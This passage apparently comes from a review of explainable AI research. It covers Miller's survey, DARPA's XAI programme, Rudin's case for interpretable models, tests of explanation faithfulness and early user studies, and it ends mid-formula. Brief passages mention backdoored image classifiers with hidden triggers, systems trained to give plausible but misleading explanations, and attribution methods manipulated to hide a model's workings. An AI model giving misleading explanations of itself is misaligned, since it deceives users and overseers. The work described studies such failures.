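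Tim Miller, a computer scientist in Melbourne, argued in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) that much of the necessary evidence already existed in other disciplines. He surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. He complained that most explainable AI researchers relied on their own intuitions about what made a good explanation, although people who understand a model well are badly placed to judge what will help someone who doesn't.

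The finding with the clearest consequences for AI was that people who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened instead of something else. *Explainable AI* (2017), which Miller wrote with colleagues, adds that such questions are often easier to answer, because the explainer only needs to know the difference between the two cases. This helps with the loan applicant whose refusal had two correct explanations, because the one she needs depends on whom she compares herself with. If she asks why the bank refused her and approved a neighbour who also has a job and savings but has never missed a payment, the answer is her missed payment. If she asks about a friend who also missed a payment but has repaid an earlier loan, the answer is that she has not repaid one.

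Miller also found that people expect one or two causes out of the many that contributed, and that they find causes more satisfying than statistics. Explanations are also part of a conversation, so a good explainer considers what the listener already believes. A list of SHAP values, with a number for every input, fits this description poorly. But people select causes in biased ways, and an explanation that imitates them could be satisfying and wrong. Lipton had warned that developers who try to please users might, deliberately or not, train systems to give plausible but misleading explanations. Miller's findings are therefore useful for deciding how to present an explanation, but not for checking whether it is faithful to the model.

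### DARPA's explainable AI programme

DARPA called for proposals for its explainable AI programme in August 2016, and work ran from May 2017 to 2021. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019) describes the intended user as someone who has to act on a system's output. One example was an intelligence analyst who must decide which recommendations to report from software that often raises false alarms. Another was an operator sending an autonomous vehicle on a mission. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2017), a set of slides by the programme's first manager, lists the questions that such users should be able to answer, including "Why not something else?" and "When can I trust you?"

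Eleven teams built systems, using three broad strategies:

| Strategy | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Deep explanation | Change a deep network, or train a second one, so that it also produces reasons | Raytheon BBN matched neurons to concepts, so that a system could call something a bicycle because it had two wheels and handlebars |
| Interpretable models | Train models with a structure that people can read | The University of Texas at Dallas used a family of models that includes decision trees |
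| Model induction | Experiment on a trained model to infer a simpler one | Charles River Analytics added and removed concepts, recorded the effects, and built a causal model from them |

A twelfth team, at the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, studied the psychology of explanation, and the Naval Research Laboratory ran the evaluation. Gunning and Aha wrote that only experiments with people could show whether an explanation worked, although measuring explainability automatically would be convenient. The plan was to have people use four versions: the system without its explanations, with some of them, with all of them, and a leading system that could not give explanations. Comparing the same system with and without explanations isolates their effect, a control that the husky experiment with LIME had lacked. Comparing it with the leading system shows whether the developers gave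 up performance to make it explainable.

The evaluators planned to measure whether users liked the explanations, could predict the system's behaviour in new situations, did their task better, and trusted the system appropriately. By the last measure, an explanation fails if it leads users to trust a wrong answer, even if they are satisfied with it.

About 12,700 people took part in the programme's studies, 10,800 of them without supervision, for example through online job sites. *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a slide presentation by Gunning's successor, Turek, lists the main findings. Users preferred systems that explained their decisions. Explanations improved users' performance only if the task was hard enough for them to need help, and were most useful when the AI was wrong. The effort of interpreting an explanation could also make people do worse. Turek gives no effect sizes, so it is unclear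 how large the benefits were.

Some individual projects had more definite results. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University worked on "poisoned" image classifiers, which an attacker has trained to make a mistake whenever a hidden trigger, such as a coloured patch, appears. As of September 2020, a person using their explanation tool was better at finding such classifiers than automated systems alone. In another project, Rutgers University and GE Healthcare showed radiologists example images chosen to teach them how an algorithm detected collapsed lungs. The radiologists were better at predicting the algorithm's answer than the condition itself. They had learned something about the algorithm, but this did not show that they could diagnose patients more accurately.

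Looking back in 2021, the programme's managers counted its carefully designed user studies among its main achievements, and said that the best teams had combined computer scientists with psychologists. The psychology team had been asked for a computational model that would predict how well an explanation worked, but it produced only descriptive models. The managers had also planned to test the teams on shared problems, but soon decided that covering a wide range of subjects would be more useful, so nobody could rank the methods against one another. They concluded that no single method would suit everyone, since a doctor explains a diagnosis differently to a colleague and to a patient. They also concluded that the field still lacked established measures of whether an explanation works.

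### Whether explainability costs accuracy

DARPA assumed at the start that accuracy and explainability were in tension. Gunning and Aha illustrate this with a chart on which deep learning has the highest performance and the lowest explainability, while decision trees are at the opposite corner. They call the chart "notional", meaning that it wasn't based on measurements.

Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, objected that the chart presented a belief as if it were a result. Its axes had no units, and it was unclear which algorithms would reproduce it. It would be unfair, for example, to use a decision-tree method from 1984 to represent interpretable models in a comparison with deep learning from 2018. By Lipton's distinctions, a model can be easy to understand in one sense and hard in another, which a chart with a single axis for explainability can't show.

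The programme itself found some evidence against a simple trade-off between accuracy and explainability. Guided Zoom, a technique from the University of California, Berkeley, checks whether the evidence behind a classifier's guess resembles the evidence it learned from in training, and can then correct the guess. According to Turek, it raised accuracy from 82.3% to 85.0% on pictures of birds, from 86.9% to 88.3% on dogs and from 87.5% to 88.9% on aircraft. The underlying network was still a black box, so the result shows that explanation tools can make a black box more accurate, but not that a model people can follow would be equally accurate.

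Rudin made the stronger claim for data with meaningful inputs, such as a person's age or debts. She had worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid from messy records, some of them about cables from the 1890s. On a fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1%. Much larger gains came from reading the models to find mistakes in the data and correcting them. She recalled in an interview with Scallan (2026), *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity*, that her first attempt with a black box had recommended repairs that made no sense. When she switched to simple models, the power company's engineers could see what was wrong and help fix it. This is one researcher's account of her own project, but it shows that a comparison on fixed data leaves out people's ability to improve a model they understand.

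### Rudin's argument against explaining black boxes

Rudin argues against post-hoc explanation, such as using a simple model to explain a bank's black box. If the simple model agreed with the black box on every possible applicant, the bank could use the simple model instead. If they sometimes disagree, the explanation is wrong for some applicants, and no applicant can tell whether she is one of them. Even when the two models agree, they may do so for different reasons, as in the dispute over race and COMPAS, a secret model used by courts. Rudin adds that an equally accurate interpretable model usually exists, so high-stakes decisions should use one.

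The dilemma works well against explanations that stand in for the whole model, such as TREPAN's trees, but less well against narrower claims about a model. The statement "You would have got the loan if you had not missed a payment" can be exactly true of a black box without being able to replace it. Rudin objects that such statements leave out too much. One applicant may find it easier to reduce her debts and another to find a better-paid job, and the bank doesn't know which is easier for whom, so it may tell an applicant about the harder option. Rudin makes a similar complaint about saliency maps, giving an example in which the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look almost the same on a picture of a dog. These are good reasons to doubt that such explanations are sufficient, but they do not show that the explanations are false.

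So the argument depends heavily on the claim about accuracy. If the only interpretable model available were much less accurate, a bank or hospital would have to weigh the harm from extra mistakes against the harm from imperfect explanations. Rudin's best-known evidence that it rarely has to comes from predicting whether people in Broward County, Florida, would be arrested again within two years. An algorithm called CORELS produced a model that predicts an arrest if any of these is true:

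- the person is male and aged 18 to 20
- the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences
- the person has more than three prior offences.

CORELS searches for the list of rules with the lowest value of

share of training cases it gets wrong + λ × number of rules

where λ is the price of an extra rule. At a λ of 0.005, a rule has to reduce the error by at least half a percentage point to earn its place. The number of possible lists is enormous, but mathematical shortcuts let CORELS find the best one for these data in under a minute. *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, of which Rudin was an author, compares its lists with COMPAS. Over ten splits of the data, *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017) reports an average accuracy of 66.5% for CORELS and 66.0% for COMPAS, a difference much smaller than the variation between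 splits.

The short list also leaves less room for data errors. COMPAS uses more than 130 facts about each person, and Rudin notes that typing errors are common. If each entry had an independent 1% chance of being wrong, about 73% of people would have at least one error. With only age, sex and prior offences to enter, the figure would be about 3%.

But simplicity did not make the predictions fair. Both CORELS and COMPAS wrongly predicted arrest much more often for Black people than for white people. CORELS's three rules make it easier to argue about why, since anyone can see that they depend on age and past offences. The comparison is also limited evidence about complex models, because Rudin believes that COMPAS is itself fairly simple and that people could interpret it if its owner published it. Her example shows that the courts did not need a secret model, but she has to rely on other studies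 for the claim that complicated machine learning does no better on this problem.

In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO asked competition entrants to build a black-box model of credit risk and then explain it. Rudin and her colleagues entered an interpretable model instead. *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2018) describes their model, which computes a score for each of several meaningful groups of inputs and combines those scores into an overall risk. The model was as accurate as other neural networks and won a prize.

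The team also gave each applicant a short rule as the reason for their rating, and checked that the rule held for every past case it covered. *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (2021) describes an applicant whom the model rated as high-risk. All 700 earlier cases that met the same conditions had received the same rating. A rule can still fit every past case because of a correlation, as the reason in the letter blaming a loan applicant for renting nearly did. But here, anyone who doubts the reason can check it against the model itself.

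FICO had good reason to expect a trade-off to be worth exploring. Lipton reports that it already used a simple kind of model for its credit scores, partly because people could interpret it. Commercial incentives often favor models that people can't interpret. Rudin points out that a company would struggle to charge for each use of three rules that anyone can copy. Interpretable models can also take more work to build. One of Rudin's medical collaborators spent months trying to make a simple scoring system by hand before an algorithm helped him.

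### Many equally accurate models

To explain why simple models do so well on such data, Rudin uses an idea from the statistician Leo Breiman. A dataset often allows many different models that are almost equally accurate. The collection is called the Rashomon set, after the Japanese film. For a chosen tolerance ε, it contains every model f such that

error(f) ≤ lowest error + ε

In 2018, Rudin hypothesized that if the set of accurate models for a dataset is large and varied, it probably contains at least one simple model. She supported this by observing that very different algorithms often perform about equally well on the same data.

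Random variation in the outcomes helps make the set large. Whether a person is arrested depends on much that no record contains, so even a good model is often wrong. Suppose two models are each right about two-thirds of the time on 1,000 test cases. The standard error of each accuracy is about 1.5 percentage points, so a one-point gap between them could easily be chance. A complicated model may find extra patterns in such data, but many of them will not hold for new people. Rudin told Scallan that by 2026 she and her collaborators had proved several results showing that, under general conditions, simple models match complex ones when the data are noisy.

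This supports Rudin's case for interpretable models, but it also creates a problem for any kind of explanation. Two models in the same Rashomon set can be equally accurate overall and reach different decisions on the same applicant. She can then see exactly why an interpretable model rejected her, even though an equally good model would have approved her. An input can also matter a great deal in one model and not at all in another. Rudin considers this variety an advantage, because experts can choose a model that is easy to understand or satisfies a fairness requirement. She also suggests examining the whole set to find out which inputs matter in every good model. That is a better way to learn about the world than explaining one model, but the applicant's outcome still depends on which model the bank chose.

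People can test whether an accurate simple model exists for each problem. Rudin proposed forbidding black boxes in certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. She also proposed a weaker rule that would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. These reports would at least provide measurements in place of DARPA's notional chart.

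### Images and language

The strongest reply to Rudin is that nobody knows of a simple equivalent of a modern image or language model. Lipton had warned in 2016 that some arguments against black boxes seemed to rule out any model that could match people at complex tasks. The noise argument is also much weaker for a clear photograph of a dog. People rarely disagree about what it shows, so a complicated model has more real patterns to find. The ImageNet contests were open to simple models, and deep networks beat the alternatives by a wide margin.

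Rudin accepted that deep learning has large advantages in computer vision, and that short lists of rules about pixels make no sense. She therefore changed what counts as interpretable, and with her colleagues built networks that identify a bird by comparing parts of its picture with parts of training pictures. During training, a special layer near the end of the network learns typical examples for each species, such as the head or throat of a clay-coloured sparrow. The network then measures how closely parts of a new picture resemble these examples, multiplies each similarity by a weight, and adds up the results for each species. The examples shown to the user are therefore part of the calculation, unlike a saliency map, which is computed afterwards. Rudin reported that these networks were about as accurate as the ordinary networks they were based on.

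A person can follow the final comparison and the sum, but the many layers below, which compute the similarities, are still an ordinary deep network. If the network matches a sparrow's throat to the wrong example, the user can see the match but not why the network scored the two as similar. Such a network is more interpretable than the original, but nobody can follow its whole decision rule. Rudin would not insist on that, since she thinks each subject needs its own definition of interpretability. This flexibility makes her position easier to defend for images, but it weakens the contrast with post-hoc explanation, because part of the model remains unexplained.

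Language models are an even harder case, because the same model may answer a medical question, write a program and translate a letter, and there is no short list of meaningful inputs from which to build a score. In her 2026 interview with Scallan, Rudin still took her main examples of unnecessary black boxes from loans, criminal risk and healthcare, where the data are noisy. Her laboratory also planned to work on cancer detection and interpretable AI-generated music.

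For many decisions based on tabular data about people, Rudin's evidence is strong enough that anyone who wants to use a black box should first show that it is more accurate than an interpretable model. Users of large language models have no comparable interpretable alternative, so the accuracy of post-hoc explanations matters much more for them.

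## 2017–2024: tests of whether explanations are true to the model

People who use large models depend on post-hoc explanations, so they need a way to check whether those explanations are faithful. They usually can't compare an explanation with the correct one, because for most models nobody has the correct one, as Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*.

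Researchers can build special cases in which they know the correct explanation, as the inventors of LIME did with classifiers that used at most ten words. Stefanowski (2026), in *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data*, writes that the field still has too few datasets with known correct explanations. He also describes experiments by Guidotti which suggest that high fidelity is a poor guide to correctness. Some of the methods Guidotti tested missed important inputs.

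Researchers can test whether an explanation of an ordinary trained network is faithful only indirectly, by checking for effects that should follow if it is. For example, destroying what the network has learned should change the explanation, and deleting the inputs that the explanation ranks highest should make the network less accurate. Every such test relies on further assumptions, and most disputes since 2018 have been about them.

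### Replacing the trained weights with random ones

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether saliency maps depend on the trained network at all. They replaced the weights nearest an ImageNet classifier's output with random numbers and redrew the map for the same picture. They then worked backwards through the network in 17 steps until every weight was random. A fully randomised network recognises nothing, so if its map looks the same as the original map, the map can hardly be showing what the trained network had learned.

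Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed, but maps from guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM hardly did. Guided backpropagation is a variant of the gradient method that discards negative gradients at each ReLU during the backward pass. Guided Grad-CAM combines it with Grad-CAM, and its maps had helped online workers name the object a map was meant to show.

Adebayo and colleagues noticed that these maps look like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in a picture without using a trained model. They explained why using a network with a single convolutional layer, where the gradient at a pixel depends on which nearby units are active. The pattern of active units, and therefore the gradient, is constant across a uniform part of the picture but changes at an edge. The edge therefore appears in the map even if the weights are random. Someone who sees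 the outline of a bird and knows that the network answered "bird" can easily assume the outline is the reason for the answer.

For Integrated Gradients, the result depended on how the researchers compared the maps. The method multiplies each average slope by the pixel's distance from the baseline. Suppose that the baseline is black and a row of five pixels has the values 0, 0, 1, 1 and 0, where 0 is black. Randomising the weights might have this effect:

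| | Average slopes | Attributions |
|---|---|---|
| Trained weights | 0.5, −0.2, 0.8, −0.6, 0.3 | 0, 0, 0.8, −0.6, 0 |
| Random weights | −0.4, 0.1, −0.7, 0.9, 0.2 | 0, 0, −0.7, 0.9, 0 |

A map that shows only the size of each attribution has a bright stroke in the same place both times, because the stroke comes from the picture. With the signs included, each bright pixel has opposite signs in the two maps. Adebayo and colleagues found the same pattern in real maps. The sizes stayed similar, but the signed maps' correlation with the original fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers.

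In a second test, they trained networks on pictures with shuffled labels. These networks memorised more than 95% of their training labels but did no better than chance on new pictures. Guided backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as evidence for the answer.

Yona and Greenfeld replied in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) that the choice of pictures could have produced these results. A picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so highlighting the digit might be correct for both the trained network and the random one. They designed tasks in which the correct maps for the two networks should differ. In one, they placed two small photographs together, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the one that belonged to a certain group. Guided backpropagation highlighted both photographs for a random network. For the trained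 network, both it and the plain gradient highlighted only the espresso. The evidence is mostly example maps from a few artificial tasks, but it shows that guided backpropagation can respond to training.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, pointed out that the test also favors noisy maps, because it gives better scores to maps that change more. They proved that, for a common measure of similarity between pictures, a method that returned unrelated random dots each time would score close to the best possible. This may partly explain why plain gradients do well, since gradient maps of deep networks are noisy.

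They also argued that a faithful map should keep some of its structure when only the upper layers are random. If the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, the output cannot depend on it, whatever the weights above, so the lake should stay dark in the map. This is a good reason not to expect the map to change completely before every layer has been randomised, but it does not explain why guided backpropagation's maps looked the same after Adebayo and colleagues had randomised them all.

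Binder and colleagues instead covered parts of pictures with blurred patches and measured the effect on the output. Guided backpropagation did much better on this test than plain gradients or Integrated Gradients, so two reasonable tests of faithfulness ranked the same methods in opposite orders.

Binder and colleagues accept the test's basic premise that a good explanation must depend on the model. The test can expose a method that gives the same map for every network on every task, which would be useless for finding a network's faults. Passing shows much less, because a method that highlighted random dots each time would also pass, but researchers still sometimes treat a pass as confirmation. For example, *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the test to a new kind of image classifier, finds little similarity between the maps before and after randomisation, and concludes that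 the highlighted regions are what the model uses.

### Removing the pixels ranked most important

The inventors of Integrated Gradients distrusted the common test of deleting a map's highest-ranked pixels, because the altered pictures are unlike the training data. Hooker and colleagues measured the effect of this mismatch by replacing a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet pictures with the average colour. A network's accuracy fell from 76.7% to 0.5%, but a new network trained on pictures damaged in the same way reached 63.5%. The damaged pictures still contained most of the information needed to classify them, and the first network had failed mainly because it hadn't been trained on pictures like these.

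Their own test, called ROAR (remove and retrain), therefore includes retraining:

1. Use the explanation method to rank the pixels of every training and test picture.
2. Replace the highest-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% with the average colour.
3. Train five new networks from scratch on the altered pictures and average their accuracy.
4. Compare the result with the accuracy after removing random pixels.

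The better the ranking, the further accuracy should fall when the highest-ranked pixels are removed. On three large collections of photographs, at every level of removal, removing the pixels ranked highest by plain gradients, guided backpropagation or Integrated Gradients reduced accuracy less than removing random pixels. SmoothGrad, which averages the maps for 15 noisy copies of a picture, did no better than random removal. Two variants of SmoothGrad reduced accuracy far more than random removal did. One squares the values before averaging them, and the other, VarGrad, measures how much they vary between the copies.

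ROAR never tests the network that the explanation describes, so its results may not count against the basic methods as strongly as they seem to. Take the earlier bank whose model uses only savings, although everyone in its data with savings also owns a home. A faithful explanation of that model would identify savings as what it uses. But if a tester deletes savings from the records and retrains, the new model will use home ownership and be just as accurate, so the faithful explanation will seem to have failed. Hooker and colleagues recognised that duplicated information could have this effect, and they tested several levels of removal partly to detect it. Pictures contain a lot of duplicated information because neighbouring pixels are usually alike.

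The shape of the removed area therefore matters a lot. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, whose latest version dates from 2026, compared two ways of damaging pictures of birds. Neither makes any use of a model:

| Share of the picture removed | Accuracy after removing scattered random pixels | Accuracy after removing one random rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 76% | 66% |
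| 30% | 73% | 44% |
| 50% | 71% | 28% |
| 70% | 68% | 17% |
| 90% | 62% | 5% |

On ROAR, a randomly placed rectangle scores far better as an explanation than scattered dots do. Song and colleagues then blurred the maps from a range of methods, which makes the removed areas more solid. Blurring uses only the map, so it can't add information about the network, but it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the score on a variant of the test called ROAD in 78 of 81.

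They also give a small example of how a worse explanation can score higher. The inputs are two coin flips, and the correct label is always the first coin. Some models rely on the first coin and some on the second, and an accurate explanation identifies which. A rule that always names the first coin reveals nothing about any model, but it scores higher because deleting the first coin always removes the information needed to predict the label. ROAR can therefore reward a method for finding what is informative in the data, whether or not the model uses it.

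Hooker and colleagues noticed that the two successful relatives of SmoothGrad tended to remove whole objects while the other methods removed scattered pixels, so some of that success may come from the shape of the maps. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports something similar for small pictures. Integrated Gradients did badly, as removing up to 70% of the pixels by its ranking had no effect on accuracy, while Grad-CAM, whose maps are smooth, did well. Smoothing the maps of the paper's own method raised its score to about Grad-CAM's. A high ROAR score is therefore not enough to show that a map is faithful. A low score can come from an unfaithful ranking, or from a faithful one whose pixels had near-duplicates beside them.

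### Whether attention weights explain a prediction

In language processing, the best-known dispute about faithfulness was over attention weights. Many language systems of the late 2010s used a recurrent network, which reads a text in order and produces a list of activations for each word. An attention layer then gives each word a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and the system bases its answer on the weighted sum of the activations. Researchers often highlighted the words with the largest weights as an explanation. This seemed more reliable than a saliency map because the weights are part of the system's calculation.

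In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) argued that if attention weights were a faithful explanation, they should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should lead to a different output. They found that neither was consistently true. The rank correlation between attention and gradients averaged 0.37 on film reviews and about 0.1 on posts about baseball and hockey. In simpler models that processed each word separately, it was around 0.65 on both datasets.

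One negative review in Jain and Wallace's paper includes the phrase "what a waste of time". The model gave it a score of 0.01, where 1 is positive, and its attention weights emphasised "waste". They found another set of weights that emphasised "was" and gave the same score. Shuffling the weights at random typically changed the score by only 0.006.

This can happen because a recurrent network's activations for one word also carry information from the words around it. Several positions can therefore support nearly the same prediction, and the weights can shift almost freely among them without changing the output much. Suppose the activations for three words contribute −4.6, −4.5 and −4.7 before weighting. If the first word gets 90% of the weight and the others 5% each, the weighted sum is −4.60. If the third word gets the 90%, the sum is about −4.69. The logistic function turns both into a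 score of about 0.01.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the comparison with gradients but objected to the search for alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had altered the weights separately for each text without changing the rest of the model, so no trained model had produced them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that an explanation doesn't have to be the only correct one. The applicant whose loan the bank refused, for example, had two correct explanations.

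They proposed tests of their own. The first forced the model to weight every word equally. On the sports posts, its F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, fell only from 0.942 to 0.934. Attention could explain little there because the model barely needed it. On hospital records of patients with and without diabetes, the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706. They also retrained the model from different random starting points to see how much attention varied between runs. For one group of the diabetes records it varied a lot, which makes the alternatives Jain and Wallace found less remarkable.

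Wiegreffe and Pinter also trained whole models to give nearly the same outputs as the original while spreading their attention as differently as possible. They succeeded on all four of their remaining datasets, though the alternatives were less extreme than those of Jain and Wallace. To find out whether the original weights were any better than these alternatives, they gave each set to a simpler model that saw every word in isolation. Its F1 scores were:

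| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Film-review sentences | Full film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for every word | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simpler model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original attention model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Model trained to attend differently | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights capture something about which words matter for the task, but this doesn't show that they explain the original model, since a good list of medical keywords might also help the simpler model. The models with different attention don't show that the original weights fail to explain the original model, either. Each is a separate model, and its weights could accurately describe its own calculation.

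Later work also questioned this test. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) objects that a model trained to copy another's outputs, including its mistakes, will tend to use the same patterns in the data, which makes different attention weights harder to find. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports a failed attempt to train such models to answer questions and to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Attention may therefore be less interchangeable in those tasks than in sorting texts into two classes.

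The two sides ended up disagreeing less than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter wrote that the alternative models should make researchers hesitate before treating attention as the one faithful account of a prediction, but they defended it as a plausible explanation and a partial view of the model. The experiments used recurrent networks with a single attention layer, so the numbers do not carry over directly to modern language models, which have many attention layers.

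### When explanation methods disagree

Jain and Wallace treated disagreement with gradients as evidence against attention as an explanation, but established explanation methods often disagree with one another too. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods at work. Twenty-two almost always applied more than one method to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One recalled a refused loan where a bankruptcy appeared in one explanation as a factor for refusal and in another as a factor against it.

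The interviewees cared about which inputs ranked highest, in what order, and whether each pushed the output up or down. They did not mind that the numbers differed, because LIME and SHAP use different scales. Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into measures. If one method's top three inputs are income, debts and savings, and another's are debts, income and age, they share two of three, so their feature agreement is 2/3. No input has the same position in both lists, so their rank agreement is 0. They applied such measures to six methods on four datasets, with models ranging from simple regression to deep networks, and found that the methods often disagreed.

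They then showed pairs of conflicting explanations to 24 data scientists and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, people used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing their favourite method, or did not know how to decide. The sample was small, but Moshkovitz and colleagues found a similar problem in 2026. Of the 34 researchers and practitioners they surveyed, 15 said a major difficulty was not knowing how to check the quality of an explanation. Eight had either not tested faithfulness or had assumed it. Fifteen had compared explanations with expert knowledge, which tests plausibility. Yet 56% of 617 recent papers in the same study claimed to evaluate faithfulness.

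Disagreement does not always mean that one explanation is wrong. Integrated Gradients can correctly give the same savings full credit or none, depending on the baseline input used for comparison. In practice, tables of attributions are rarely labeled with the question they were computed to answer. Someone who wants to hide how a model works can also make attribution methods produce misleading results.

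*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training a model both to be accurate and to make different explanation methods agree about it. Developers can choose how much weight to give agreement. Users would then not have to choose between conflicting explanations, but two methods can agree and both be misleading. The paper does not address that problem and treats explanations as one of several signals for checking a model.

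### An impossibility theorem

The tests so far measured particular methods on particular networks, so a better method might have passed them. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a limit for a whole class of methods, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients, in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. It restricts what a user can learn from an attribution about how the model behaves near one input, such as whether slightly more savings would raise a loan applicant's score.

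The lender whose score rises until savings reach £10,000 and then stays level gives the basic idea. With savings x in units of £10,000, the score is min(x, 1). Compare it with two other lenders, for an applicant with £20,000 and a baseline of no savings:

| Lender's score | Score at x = 0 | Score at x = 2 | Attribution to savings | Effect of saving a little more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| min(x, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 | None |
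| x/2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Score rises |
| 2x up to x = 1, then 3 − x | 0 | 1 | 1 | Score falls |

Savings are the only input, so completeness requires the attribution to equal the whole difference between the two scores, which is 1 for all three lenders. An applicant who sees only that number cannot tell whether to save more. The gradient at x = 2 is 0 for the first lender, 0.5 for the second and −1 for the third, so in this example it correctly shows whether saving more would help in each case. It is still a poor guide to how the score came to be higher than the baseline's.

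The theorem extends this to models with many inputs. It covers every attribution method with two properties:

- **Completeness:** the property described for Integrated Gradients, using the average output if the baseline consists of many inputs.
- **Linearity:** if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, then each input gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone.

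It also requires two assumptions about the setting. First, the input must be able to vary around its present value, and the baseline must include cases outside that neighbourhood. Second, the possible models must be flexible enough to behave one way near the applicant and another way further off. Neural networks of moderate size are this flexible, but linear models aren't, and all the common methods give correct answers for them.

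Suppose the user answers yes or no after seeing the attribution. Let p be her chance of correctly answering yes, and q her chance of correctly answering no, each for the model on which she does worst. Someone who ignores the attribution and tosses a coin has p + q = 1. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that with any complete and linear method,

p + q ≤ 1

The proof works by changing the model's behaviour far from the applicant. However the model behaves near her, changes elsewhere can give the input any attribution. Any given attribution could therefore come from a model whose score rises with savings or from one whose score falls, and a user who sees only the attribution cannot tell which.

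Explanation methods might work better on real models than the worst-case bound suggests, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images. They then used each method's explanations to judge whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that input at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing in almost every case. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tables, but no method did much better than guessing on images. The image tests treated each pixel as a separate input, so they do not rule out that a map identifies the right region.

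Despite these results, SHAP values still divide up the difference between an output and the baseline, as they are defined to do. The mistake is to read a large positive value as advice to increase the input, or a value of zero as proof that the model ignores it. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility rules had no effect on the measured benefit to patients.

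Their remedy is to decide on the question first and then put it to the model directly, by changing the input and running the model again. If the output can change by at most L for each unit of input, then n random trials within a distance δ will detect a change of size ε with a probability of at least

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

Five trials are enough for a probability of 92% when L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01. The number of runs needed grows very quickly when inputs can act together. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate about 20,000 runs for ten inputs, such as ten pixels of a watermark on an X-ray.

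*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attributions to single inputs fail even for some very simple functions with one group of correlated inputs, and proposes scoring groups instead. In the earlier loan example, a group score could report the 30 points that income and the debt record added only in combination, instead of splitting them between the two. But the user then has to understand the groups, which may be harder than reading a list of single inputs.

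*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that when equally accurate models can rely differently on two correlated inputs, no ranking of those inputs can be both faithful to each model and stable across models, unless it declines to order them. For example, savings and home ownership may be so closely correlated that one model relies mostly on savings and another, equally accurate, mostly on home ownership. A faithful ranking has to put a different input first for each model, so it can't also be the same for both, as stability requires. Averaging over many models can make a ranking more stable, but the average may not describe the one model that the bank uses.

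## 2018–2026: experiments on whether explanations help people

From 2018, researchers ran larger and better-controlled user studies to find out how explanations affect the people who read them. Even an explanation that is faithful to the model may not help its reader. A loan officer who sees how a bank's model scored one applicant might become better at predicting its score for the next, notice a mistake in the model, make better decisions overall, or simply trust the model more. Any of these effects can occur without the others. Trusting the model more will improve her decisions if it is usually right and she used to ignore it, but she will do worse if she stops catching its mistakes.

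### Seeing how a simple model works

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments in which a total of 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment. For some people, the model was a weighted sum of only two of these facts, floor area and number of bathrooms, and for others it used all eight. Half of each group could see the weights, while the other half had a black box. The two versions gave the same predictions for ordinary apartments, so only the presentation differed. The weights were a perfectly faithful explanation because they showed exactly how the model calculated each price.

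For each apartment, participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its actual prediction, and then estimated the price themselves. People who could see the weights of the two-input model were best at guessing its predictions, but they followed the model no more closely than people with the eight-input black box did. Their estimates would have been better if they had followed it more closely, since the model was more accurate on average than they were.

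The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms, so its prediction was too high. People who could see how much the model added per bathroom corrected the prediction less than people who could not. The researchers found the same result when they repeated the experiment with 750 new participants and prices cut to a tenth.

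In the third experiment, people estimated each price before they saw the model. The researchers could then calculate how far the model's advice moved them:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

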